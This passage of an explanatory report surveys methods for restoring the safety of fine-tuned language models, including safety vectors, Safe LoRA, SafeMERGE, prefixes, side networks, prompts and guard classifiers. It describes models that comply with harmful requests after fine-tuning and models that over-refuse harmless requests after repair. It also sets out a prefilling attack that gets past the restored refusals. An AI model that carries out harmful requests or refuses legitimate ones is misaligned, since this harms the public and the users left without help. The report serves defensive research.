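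The patch barely changed task scores. The LoRA mathematics model solved 26.4% of school arithmetic problems both before and after it, and the coding model's score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%. The coding model remained the least safe of the five, with a harmful compliance rate of 20.9% after the patch.

The 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from the same list as the test questions, which favours the method. But the vector also worked on a separate list with different topics, where the LoRA models' average fell from 18.2% to 5.9%. It worked less well on a Vietnamese translation of the 550 questions. The average for two LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still far too high for a public product.

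RESTA has an optional step called DARE. Before adding the vector, the engineer sets a random 30% of the customer's weight changes to zero and divides the rest by 0.7 to compensate. This lowered the LoRA average on the original list by about another percentage point, to 12.2%.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) rebuilt RESTA with different harmful data because the original set was unavailable, and it performed much worse. A Llama-2 model they fine-tuned on biomedical questions scored 72.6% before the repair and 57.1% after it. The base model scored 55.2%, so the repair removed nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning. They were comparing RESTA with their own method, but they did tune RESTA's settings. The quality of a safety vector evidently depends a good deal on the harmful examples used to make it, so a company that makes its own vector can't count on matching the published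 results.

### Projecting the customer's change

Safe LoRA adds nothing to the model. Instead, it trims the customer's change. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that safety training moved the weights in certain directions and that fine-tuning does damage when it departs from them. The engineer needs the weights of the released model and of the raw model it came from, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-7B, but no examples and no further training. For each layer with a LoRA update, the engineer does the following:

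1. Subtract the raw model's weights from the released model's. The result, *V*, shows what safety and instruction training changed.
2. Project the LoRA update onto the directions in *V*, which keeps the part of the update that lies along them.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the original update and its projection. The closer this is to 1, the less the update departs from those directions.
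4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace the update with its projection. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Suppose an update moves the weights 3 units along a direction that safety training used and 4 units at right angles to it. The update is 5 units long and its projection onto that direction is 3 units long, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The engineer would keep only the projection if the threshold were 0.7, but the whole update if it were 0.5.

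An exact projection requires inverting a large matrix, so Hsu and colleagues use the approximation *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖, where ‖*V*‖ is the overall size of *V*. Computing it took 0.009 seconds instead of 2.2, and it often gave better results. Unlike a true projection, it scales each part of the update according to how strongly the earlier training changed the weights in that direction, so changes in directions that training barely affected nearly vanish.

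The similarity test always gives an update and its exact opposite the same score. So it can show that an update has departed from the directions used in safety training, but not whether an update along those directions makes the model safer or less safe.

Safe LoRA still worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests at 2.25 on average, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. Safe LoRA brought that down to 1.09, and the model's score for general conversation rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. Hsu and colleagues also report that the share of answers with no refusal phrase fell from 86.7% to 6.7%. The starting figure probably exaggerates the damage, because a model that carried out that many harmful requests would have had an average rating well above 2.25.

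In a harder test, Hsu and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. For Llama-2, Safe LoRA reduced the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. Llama-3 needed projection in about 35% of its layers, compared with 11% for Llama-2. The researchers attribute this difference to Llama-3's weaker safety training.

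Llama-3 lost almost no safety when it was fine-tuned only on harmless summaries. Safe LoRA then lowered the share from 7.3% to 7.0% and reduced summary quality by 1.4 points. An engineer should therefore measure how much safety a model has lost before repairing it, since repairing a model that has lost little can make it worse at its task for almost no gain.

*Safe Delta*, which Lu, Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, works on individual weight changes instead of whole layers. The engineer uses safety examples to estimate how much each of the customer's changes harms safety. The method keeps the changes that seem most useful relative to the harm they do, up to a limit on the total harm, and adds a small correction for the harm that remains. It needs the base model's weights and the safety examples, but not the customer's data.

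### Replacing only the layers or neurons that drifted

SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's similarity test to find the damaged layers but repairs them differently. The engineer first trains a separate LoRA adapter on harmful requests paired with refusals, starting from the same base model. This is the safe adapter. In every layer that fails the test, the engineer blends the two updates:

new update = α × customer's update + (1 − α) × safe adapter's update.

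If the customer's training raised a weight by 0.05 and the safe adapter lowered it by 0.05, then with α at 0.8 the merged weight is 0.03 above its base value. Layers that pass the test keep the customer's update unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues usually found the best balance with α between 0.6 and 0.9.

The most demanding step is training the safe adapter, for which the paper's experiments used between 100 and 2,500 examples. A company can reuse that adapter for every model it customizes from the same base, provided the layers match. The table shows the paper's comparison of three repair methods. Each cell gives the harmful compliance rate, then the task score, both in per cent.

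| Model and task | Base | Customized | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 24.9 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, biomedicine | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 5.8 / 57.1 | 10.7 / 71.4 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 18.8 / 60.7 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B, biomedicine | 18.2 / 73.6 | 26.0 / 79.6 | 18.5 / 75.8 | 19.5 / 82.8 | 8.5 / 80.3 |

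RESTA restored safety but greatly reduced task performance, while Safe LoRA preserved performance but did little for the safety of Qwen-2 fine-tuned on mathematics. SafeMERGE had the best overall balance, though the comparison probably overstates its advantage because Djuhera and colleagues chose their safe adapter using the same lists of harmful requests as in the final evaluation. With Qwen-2, SafeMERGE also produced a model safer than the base model, so some of the gain came from new safety training rather than repair. The tests covered harmful requests and task questions, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model is most likely to handle worse after extra training on refusals.

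Seth and colleagues provide a check from outside that team. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, after which it refused 57.5% of the requests on a standard harmful list, down from 87.0% (higher is better). They then applied three patches, choosing settings for each separately.

| Version | Refused harmful requests | Medical exam score | Time to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
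| Base model | 87.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Customized model | 57.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Plain safety vector, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

The plain safety vector came from a version of the model given extra training on human preferences, whereas RESTA's comes from a copy deliberately made unsafe. SafeMERGE again did best, but it recovered only about half of the lost refusals. The times don't include training the reference models. Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for its library. The library includes all three methods, so the company has no obvious reason to favour one.

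*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) repairs individual neurons, meaning small groups of weights that each compute one number inside a layer. The engineer builds a reference model in which the effects of safety training are stronger than in the base model, and uses it with safety examples to find the neurons that matter most for refusing. Where those neurons have changed substantially in the customized model, the engineer replaces their weights with the reference model's. Seth and colleagues used their own diagnostic tool to identify roughly 450 candidate neurons in the medical model.

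Transplanting neurons assumes that safety and task skill occupy different parts of the model, which researchers dispute. Some studies, including one by Guo, Chen and colleagues that measured Fisher information, place safety in a small set of directions. But Seth and colleagues cite a 2025 study that could not cleanly separate the changes for safety from those for skill. If the same neurons serve both, replacing them would remove some of the customer's training along with the damage.

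### Retraining on one example

Further training can also repair a model, and it may take surprisingly little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals with a single training example. They collected 256 harmful requests with refusals as answers, then used an automatic procedure to select the example that would best restore the model's original behaviour on harmful requests without changing its answers on the customer's task. The selected example is a request for ways to bypass system security checks, answered with a two-sentence refusal.

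The repair trains the model on that example for ten passes, which takes one or two minutes of GPU time. Zhang and colleagues used the same example in their main experiments on several models, so another company could try it without selecting its own. The table shows what happened after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries.

| Model | Harmful compliance: base | Customized | Repaired | Summary score before and after repair |
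|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 71.3, 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 73.9, 73.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 62.4, 62.4 |

The repaired Qwen and Mistral models were only a little safer than their base models, so this method is not a reliable way to fix a base model with weak safety. However, it can undo severe damage from fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests, and the one-example repair reduced that rate to zero.

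Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training on database queries had raised the model's harmful compliance from zero to 12.4%. The repair brought it back to zero, while the database score fell only from 100% to 99.8%. They used ten examples, the minimum the service required. This is the only method in this section shown to work on a large commercial model, and the only one that a customer without the weights can use. OpenAI is now closing the self-serve version of the service, but the same approach should be possible wherever a provider accepts further training of a customized model.

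One example can be enough because different refusals push the weights in nearly the same directions. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from a single general refusal with the average gradient from the whole set. The overlap between their main directions ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across four models, where 1 means they are identical. This fits the earlier finding by Guo, Chen and colleagues that ten safety examples undid the damage from 100 Alpaca examples.

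The choice of safety example still matters. In tests on a Llama-2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, two of three general refusals reduced the rate to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice left it at 15.2%. Adding more safety examples barely improved safety and noticeably reduced task scores.

The method's greatest danger is probably over-refusal. When asked about making a bomb, a repaired Llama model refused and added "Please follow safety guidelines", almost the exact wording of its one training example. A model that has learned a stock phrase from ten repetitions might also give it in response to harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues measured skill with database queries, arithmetic, summaries and general tests, which contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. Customers of Larkfield, the invented insurer, write about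 burglary and arson every day, so the company would need to test such requests before using this repair.

### Changing the weights the task depends on least

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, use both harmful examples and the customer's data to make harmful text less probable without making the customer's answers much less probable. They measure these probabilities with the loss, the −log *p* that ordinary fine-tuning minimizes. The repair should raise the loss on harmful examples as much as possible while raising it on the customer's data by no more than 0.1.

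To do this, the engineer needs to know which weights can move without hurting the task. A small move hardly matters if the customer's loss is nearly flat around the current weight, but it matters a great deal if the loss curves steeply upwards. The Hessian matrix *H* records this curvature. If *g* is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, the change to the weights is

Δθ = *H*⁻¹*g*.

Suppose two weights affect harmful answers equally, so that *g* is 1 for both, but the customer's loss has a curvature of 10 for one and 0.5 for the other. Ignoring interactions between the weights, the formula gives steps of 0.1 and 2, which the engineer then scales down by the same factor. Nearly all of the repair therefore comes from changing the weight that the customer's task depends on less.

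A full Hessian for a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Bach and colleagues consider only the LoRA weights and estimate the inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, from a series of gradients, using a standard method called L-BFGS. They ran their experiments on a single H100, a data-centre GPU.

After fine-tuning on Dolly, the repair reduced harmful compliance from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to zero for Llama-2-7B. The loss on held-out Dolly examples rose by about 0.1 for Llama-3.1 and about 0.2 for the other two. Both increases exceed the intended limit, which the practical version of the method enforces only approximately. Qwen's arithmetic score, which fine-tuning had lowered from 76.4% to 60.2%, recovered to 75.1%. These results suggest that the repair moved the model part of the way back towards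 its base, which would be a drawback for a customer who cares only about the new task.

The repaired refusals were also easy to get around because much of the restored safety still depended on how the answer began. When Bach and colleagues started the model's answer with four words or word pieces that did not belong to a refusal, the repaired Llama-3.1 complied with 63.0% of harmful requests, compared with 78.4% for the unrepaired model and 47.4% for the base model.

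Another test measured how well Qwen's refusals survived random changes to its weights. The repaired model scored 56.1 and the unrepaired one 21.1, where a higher score means a wider margin of safety. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the repair would survive another round of fine-tuning, which moves the weights in particular directions rather than at random.

### Choosing the repair strength

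A patch that is too strong can break the model. When Seth and colleagues applied a plain safety vector at full strength to a medical model, it refused only 13.5% of harmful requests, far fewer than before the patch, and its exam score fell to 20.7%. The model had probably lost the ability to answer properly. A vector of the same kind gave the useful repair shown earlier when applied at a strength of 0.2.

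A strength that works in one paper can't simply be copied, because its effect depends on the vector it multiplies. If one team's vector is twice as long as another's, half the strength produces the same change. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 0.5, and their Chinese-language model kept close to its original skills at strengths up to about 1. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their method that adds the main directions of a single safety gradient, multiplied by a coefficient. With a coefficient below 0.8, the model still complied with too many harmful requests, and between 1.0 and 1.2 the method worked well. Above 1.2, the model refused so many harmless requests that its task score fell rapidly.

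An engineer therefore has to try several strengths and measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and task skill at each one. These are the results Larkfield might have seen in February:

| Repair strength | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Claims questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no patch) | 15% | 3% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 3% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 9% | 87% |
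| 1.0 | 4% | 22% | 78% |

Suppose Larkfield decided beforehand to accept at most 6% harmful compliance, 5% over-refusal and a two-point loss in claims accuracy. Only a strength of 0.5 meets all three limits. The lower harmful compliance at 0.75 would be a poor reason to choose that strength, because the difference between 4% and 5% may be chance, while the rise in over-refusal is too large to ignore. With 400 harmful requests, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two points. The engineer should then test the chosen strength on new requests, because picking the best of several results tends to make it look better than it is.

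The other methods have settings that need the same treatment: Safe LoRA's similarity threshold, SafeMERGE's threshold and blending weight, and the number of examples and passes in retraining. If no setting meets the limits, the company can try a more selective method or repeat the fine-tuning from the base model with safety examples mixed in. Djuhera and colleagues tested this on the mathematics version of Llama-2. With 2,500 safety examples, harmful compliance was 7.5%, the same as with SafeMERGE, but the mathematics score was one point lower.

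Repairing severe damage may take more than weight arithmetic. In tests by Seth and colleagues, a safety vector raised the average refusal rate over seven lists of harmful requests from 77.5% to 96.7% in a Llama-3.1-8B model that mathematics training had barely affected. In a Llama-3.2-3B model that programming data had badly damaged, it raised the average only from 13.6% to 68.0%. Training the second model to move away from harmful answers, a method called negative preference optimization, raised its refusal rate to 99.1%.

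The highest refusal rate isn't necessarily the best, though. The Llama-3.2-3B base model averaged 78.1%, so the version at 99.1% refused far more often than the original. The average doesn't cover harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A customer should usually aim for the base model's behaviour, or somewhat safer, and check separately that the model still answers harmless requests.

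### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments use open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the most common, Llama-2, dates from 2023. The GPT-4.1 result is an exception, and Zhang and colleagues report that their repair converges just as fast in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama-2. Neither result provides much evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, or about models that reason at length before they answer.

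The tests also mostly measure refusals, which can recover while other damage remains. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, and a weight patch raised it to 93.5%, above the original. But on adversarial questions about fair lending, the share of answers that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8% with fine-tuning. The patch lowered it to 91.7%, so it repaired very little of the damage that would worry a lender most. Larkfield's generous goodwill payments are the same kind of fault, and a patch made from refusals would probably not fix them.

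Automatic judges do nearly all of the scoring, and they can disagree widely. Seth and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1-8B model with medical training on two lists of harmful requests. It refused 79.5% of the requests on one list, where a trained classifier judged the answers, and 22.1% on the other, where a program looked for refusal phrases at the start of each answer. The lists also differed, so the judges may not explain the whole gap, but a company's conclusion about the model would have depended heavily on which test it used. Bach and colleagues had people review answers as well, which more teams should do.

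The main tests send the model one request at a time, so they don't cover a model that uses tools and acts on a customer's account, or a user who works towards a harmful request over twenty messages. Seth and colleagues list long conversations and instructions hidden in documents among the threats they did not test. They also leave open whether a repair survives repeated fine-tuning, though the results of Guo, Chen and colleagues suggest it often won't.

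### Choosing a method by access

Seth and colleagues recommend that an operator who controls the fine-tuning repeat it with a method that protects safety during training. For an operator who can edit only the finished model and has compatible reference models, they recommend starting with a weight patch that needs little compute, and trying Safe LoRA or negative preference optimization only if the patch fails the tests. The advice is sensible, but they derived it from models they had damaged themselves, not from models with an unknown history. In the table, "released weights" means the safety-trained base model and "raw weights" means the model before safety training. All the methods require the customized model's weights except retraining through a provider and adding an instruction or a filter.

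| What the operator has | Method to try | Cost | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a provider's fine-tuning service | Brief retraining on one refusal, or the provider's minimum number | Minutes of training | Over-refusal and stock phrases |
| Released and raw weights, but no examples | Safe LoRA | Seconds, with no training | Little improvement in some models, such as Qwen-2 |
| Released weights and harmful questions with compliant answers | RESTA | One training run to make the vector, then seconds for each model | Loss of task skill; secure storage for the spoiled copy |
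| Released and raw weights, and requests paired with refusals | SafeMERGE | One training run for the safe adapter, then seconds for each model | Over-refusal learned from the safe adapter |
| Released weights and safety examples | Safe Delta | Calculations on the safety examples, with no retraining | Wrong estimates of which changes do harm |
| A safety reference model and safety examples | NLSR | Building the reference model, then copying neurons | Neurons that serve both safety and the task |
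| Harmful examples and the customer's data | Curvature-aware restoration | Gradient calculations on a GPU for each model | Partial return to the base model's behaviour |
| No access to the weights or to further training | An added instruction or a filter | No change to the weights | The faults remain in the model |

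## Safety patches that leave the weights unchanged

Some safety patches add something to a fine-tuned model's input, or check its inputs and outputs, without changing its weights. Removing such a patch restores exactly the earlier model. The patch may be a learned prefix, a small extra network, a written instruction or a separate classifier. Customers of a hosted model can use only the last two.

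### A learned prefix

A language model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 "virtual tokens" in front of the user's message. Each virtual token is a list of the same length, but training sets its numbers, which needn't match any word's embedding. The prefix has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's parameters. The file takes up 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the model.

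Training the prefix requires a safer model to imitate, known as the teacher. It has two stages, and the model's own weights θ stay fixed in both:

1. **Imitation.** The teacher answers a set of prompts. The engineer then adjusts the prefix *P* to minimize −Σ log *p*(*y* | *P*, *x*; θ), where *x* is a prompt and *y* is the teacher's answer. This is the usual fine-tuning formula, except that the prefix changes instead of the weights.
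2. **Preference.** The engineer pairs each of the teacher's answers with the unpatched model's answer to the same prompt, and trains the prefix to favour the teacher's. Arif and colleagues kept a pair only if the teacher's answer was acceptable in itself and clearly safer than the other.

Imitation alone kept the text fluent but left it nearly as toxic as before, while preference training alone reduced toxicity but made the text worse. When the prefix began as a copy of the embeddings of a written safety instruction, the model gave no toxic answer to 82% of test prompts, compared with 34% when the prefix began as random numbers.

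Once a teacher model exists, training the patch takes 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of GPU time. The teacher can come from another model family, because the engineer needs only the text it generates. The patched Llama-2 gave toxic answers to 8.3% of prompts when the teacher was Aya-23, 5.0% when it was Llama-3, and 18.3% when it was a detoxified version of Llama-2 itself.

Training the prefix requires gradients from the model being patched, and using the prefix means feeding that model embeddings, which an ordinary text interface doesn't accept. A customer of a hosted service would need the provider's help.

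### What the prefix repaired

The table gives failure rates in per cent. In the toxicity tests, each model continued each prompt 25 times, and a prompt counted as a failure if any continuation was toxic. In the refusal tests, a failure was a harmful request that the model carried out.

| Test and model | No patch | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
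| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxicity, Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2-9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal, Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The toxicity tests used ordinary released models. For the refusal tests, Arif and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, so those models are the closest to a customer's. The patched versions also withstood three kinds of automated attack that had succeeded every time against the unpatched ones.

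The refusal results matter most to a company with a customized model, but they are the hardest to interpret. Arif and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so the zeros may partly reflect over-refusal. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly another model predicts the text. In all three refusal tests, the patched model and its teacher have the same perplexity to four decimal places. Either the two models gave identical answers, or someone copied the figures by mistake.

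It is also uncertain how much the patch reduces toxicity. For Llama-2 with its toxicity patch, the paper gives failure rates of 12.5%, 18.3% and 43% in different places. The 18.3% run used five continuations per prompt instead of 25, but that should have produced fewer failures than the 12.5% run. The patch clearly reduced toxicity in every case, but a company shouldn't plan around the 12.5% figure.

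The two Llama models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.6 and 0.1 points. Aya-23's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score on computer security fell from 66% to 52%.

The third set of tests measured gender bias in Llama-2 and two sizes of Vicuna, a publicly released fine-tune of Llama. The unpatched models used gendered words in 29% to 33% of sentences, and the patch cut that to 1% or less. Arif and colleagues also measured how unequally each model weighted male and female words as the next word, where zero means equally. This fell from 0.64 to 0.26 in the smaller Vicuna but only from 0.45 to 0.43 in the larger one, which kept most of its bias even though it had nearly stopped using gendered words. The printed examples suggest another drawback, because the patched model described the same sociable person when asked to continue one sentence about a friend who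 likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting.

Trained on the same toxicity data, a rank-16 LoRA adapter reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. But it had 40 million trainable parameters and slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5%. Even a rank-1 adapter, which only matched the prefix on toxicity, had 12 times as many parameters as the prefix and slowed the model by 22.5%. A company can avoid the slowdown by merging the adapter into the weights, but then it no longer has a removable patch.

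The prefix seems to do better when both have the same number of parameters. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on small Llama models compressed to run on phones. The prefix was safer at every training speed tested, sometimes by more than 20 points.

### Combining patches

A model often has several faults, so a company may want to use several patches together. Arif and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B with one patch for toxicity and another for gender bias.

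| Configuration | Prompts with a toxic answer | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 60% |
| Second patch stacked on the first | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then on bias, with replay | 58% | 3% |
| The same without replay | 58% | 9% |

Averaging the numbers in the two prefixes destroyed the protection against toxicity. Stacking meant freezing the toxicity prefix, training a second prefix with the first in place, and putting both in front of each message. Sequential training meant continuing to train the same 50 virtual tokens on the second fault. Replay, which mixes examples of the first fault into training on the second, didn't change the toxic rate but kept the text much more fluent.

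Used alone, the bias patch appeared to eliminate toxic answers, but only because the quality of the text had collapsed. A company that looked only at the safety score would have thought the patch had fixed both bias and toxicity.

Adding a third patch, for refusals, raised the toxic rate to 85% with sequential training and 93% with stacking, although the model then refused 94% and 100% of harmful requests, respectively. With the average of all three patches, the model refused only 8% of them, slightly fewer than with no patch.

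In tests by Arif and colleagues, stacking two patches lost most of the protection against toxicity, even though the second prefix had been trained to work with the first. Stacked patches are concatenated when the model runs, so this result contradicts the paper's conclusion that simple concatenation combines specialist patches into one that covers several risks. Two prefixes trained separately would probably do no better.

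Two software patches can usually coexist if they change unrelated parts of a program, but every prefix influences every answer, so a vendor can't issue a new prefix for each fault and expect customers to use them all together. It would be safer to train one replacement on all the known faults and repeat all the earlier tests, though even sequential training with replay left the toxic rate 15 points higher than the toxicity patch alone did. The experiment covers only one model, so the loss may be larger or smaller in others.

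### A side network for each customized model

*DataShield* found that a fine-tuned model's internal activity still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model complies with both. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to screen prompts. A small side network attached to the model reads its activity as it processes a prompt and scores the prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is below 0.5, the fine-tuned model answers as usual. Otherwise the user gets a refusal. The side network adds 3% to 4% to the number of parameters.

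Such a network would normally need its own training run, with harmful examples, for every customized model. Aliev and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the side network's weights. They fine-tuned a base model on 18 datasets, trained a side network for each result, and taught the hypernetwork to predict the side network from the fine-tuned model's activity. Patching a new model then takes three steps:

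1. The engineer runs 50 prompts from the customer's field through the model and averages its activity in each layer. These averages are the model's "fingerprint".
2. The hypernetwork separates the direction of each average from its size and calculates the side network's weights. This takes less than a minute on one GPU.
3. The engineer loads the side network beside the model, whose weights don't change.

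They tested this on 12 customized versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, none of which the hypernetwork had seen. On the 330 harmful requests written by Qi and colleagues, average harmful compliance fell from 22.2% to 0.0% for Llama and from 30.8% to 0.1% for Qwen. With the side networks, compliance was below 1% for every version on all three lists of requests they used. One side network generated for a LoRA-tuned model also worked on a fully fine-tuned version trained on the same data.

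The average task score fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, but some tasks lost more. Llama's score for sorting news articles by subject fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. The side network can lower a score only by refusing, so it must have wrongly refused roughly 4% of the articles. These scores are the only evidence on false alarms, and most of the test questions didn't sound dangerous, so the rate could be much higher for Larkfield's burglary and arson claims.

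For comparison, Aliev and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' method of retraining on one example. It restored refusals but reduced Llama's average task score from 69.3% to 54.0% and its science score from 86.6% to 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues had found almost no loss in their own tests. The method may be sensitive to its settings, or Aliev and colleagues may have reproduced it poorly.

Aliev and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4, Meta's general-purpose safety classifier, missed 6.7% of Qi and colleagues' requests, compared with none for HyperSafe. This comparison is of limited use because the Llama Guard figure appears to count harmful prompts that the classifier let through, while the HyperSafe figure counts harmful answers. A model may still refuse a prompt that its classifier missed.

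HyperSafe also depends on how well its builder anticipated the customer's training. When Aliev and colleagues left the instruction-following datasets out of the hypernetwork's training, harmful compliance rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Because the side network checks only the prompt, it cannot detect a harmful answer to a harmless question.

### Written instructions

The simplest patch is a sentence or two in the system prompt, the instructions sent with every message. Any customer can add one within minutes, but it usually repairs only part of the damage. In refusal tests by Arif and colleagues, a short safety instruction lowered harmful compliance from 68.0% to 28.1% in the best case and from 70.0% to 57.4% in the worst.

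Safety instructions also increase over-refusal. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a detailed safety prompt raised a model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% on harmless requests that sounded similar. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also found that prompts emphasizing safety made over-refusal worse.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that, across 13 models, changing the system prompt reliably changed how willing a model was to refuse, but had a much smaller and less consistent effect on how well it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a safety instruction therefore mostly reduces harmful answers by making the model refuse more harmless requests too. That may be worth accepting during an emergency, but not for a year.

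Fine-tuning can make a safety prompt less effective. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends leaving the safety prompt out of the training data and adding it only when the model is in use. Using the same prompt format in training and in use undid much of the model's safety training, perhaps because the model learned to give ordinary helpful answers whenever the prompt was present. Larkfield should therefore remove any safety prompt from its stored conversations before training on them.

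### Separate classifiers

A classifier, or guard model, checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever breaks the rules. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) notes that a company can update a guard quickly when someone finds a new problem, because the guard is separate from the main model. It also notes that the extra delay and computation often lead companies to choose smaller, less accurate guards.

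A guard usually adds a fraction of a second of delay. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 62 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4 and 64 for the largest Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's equivalent. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the candidates for a production system had median delays of 81 to 170 milliseconds, and the smaller candidates blocked considerably more legitimate requests. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a much lighter classifier, took 53 milliseconds on average, but one request in a hundred took about 326 milliseconds or more. A guard that checks the complete answer makes the user wait longer, because they can't start reading while the model is still writing.

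On a phone, memory and computation are a bigger problem than delay. In tests by Alfarra and colleagues, a guard raised the share of safe answers from a small Llama model from 71% to 99%, but doubled the memory and more than doubled the computation for each token. They therefore trained a prefix of 100 virtual tokens to imitate the model and guard together, giving the model's own answer where the guard would allow it and a refusal where it wouldn't. The prefix added less than 1% to the memory and less than 10% to the computation. However, it achieved only part of the guard's safety gain, and arithmetic scores fell from 52.5% to between 45% and 49%, depending on the training method.

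False alarms are probably the main obstacle for a business. In *Exstill* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. But Llama Guard 4 also appears to have missed more harmful items. In English, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 13 to 15 points below that of the developers' own guard.

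Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all messages are harmless. If Larkfield receives 10,000 messages a day and 20 are harmful, a 6.8% rate would block about 679 harmless messages from policyholders while catching at most 20 harmful ones.

A guard built for the company's own field can do far better. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a general model with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless compliance questions, while the specialized guard flagged one. At the specialized guard's rate, Larkfield would block about 42 honest messages a day. The specialized guard also missed only 6 of 369 violations, compared with 57 for the general model. The guard's developers got these figures on their own test, so a company should expect worse results on its own traffic.

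Specialized guard models also need maintenance. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The refusal rate of IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85% to zero, and all its outputs became too ambiguous to classify. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, and Alpaca contains general instructions rather than requests labelled safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning on properly labelled requests might do much less damage, but a company would still have to retest its guard after each update.

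### Stopgap or lasting repair

When a provider still runs a hosted model but no longer accepts new training for it, a customer who finds a fault can still add an external patch, such as an instruction or a classifier. The customer will then depend on that patch until the provider retires the model or the customer moves to another one.

A classifier can also be the better permanent choice when the company can state a rule that should hold whatever the model does, such as never revealing another policyholder's claim. Because the classifier works on text, it would stay in place when Larkfield tunes its assistant again in May and when it changes base models in November. A repair to the weights might not survive the May tuning and wouldn't carry over to the new base model. Prefixes and side networks also leave the weights unchanged, but an engineer fits them to a particular version of the model,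 so Larkfield would have to test them again after each tuning and probably make new ones.

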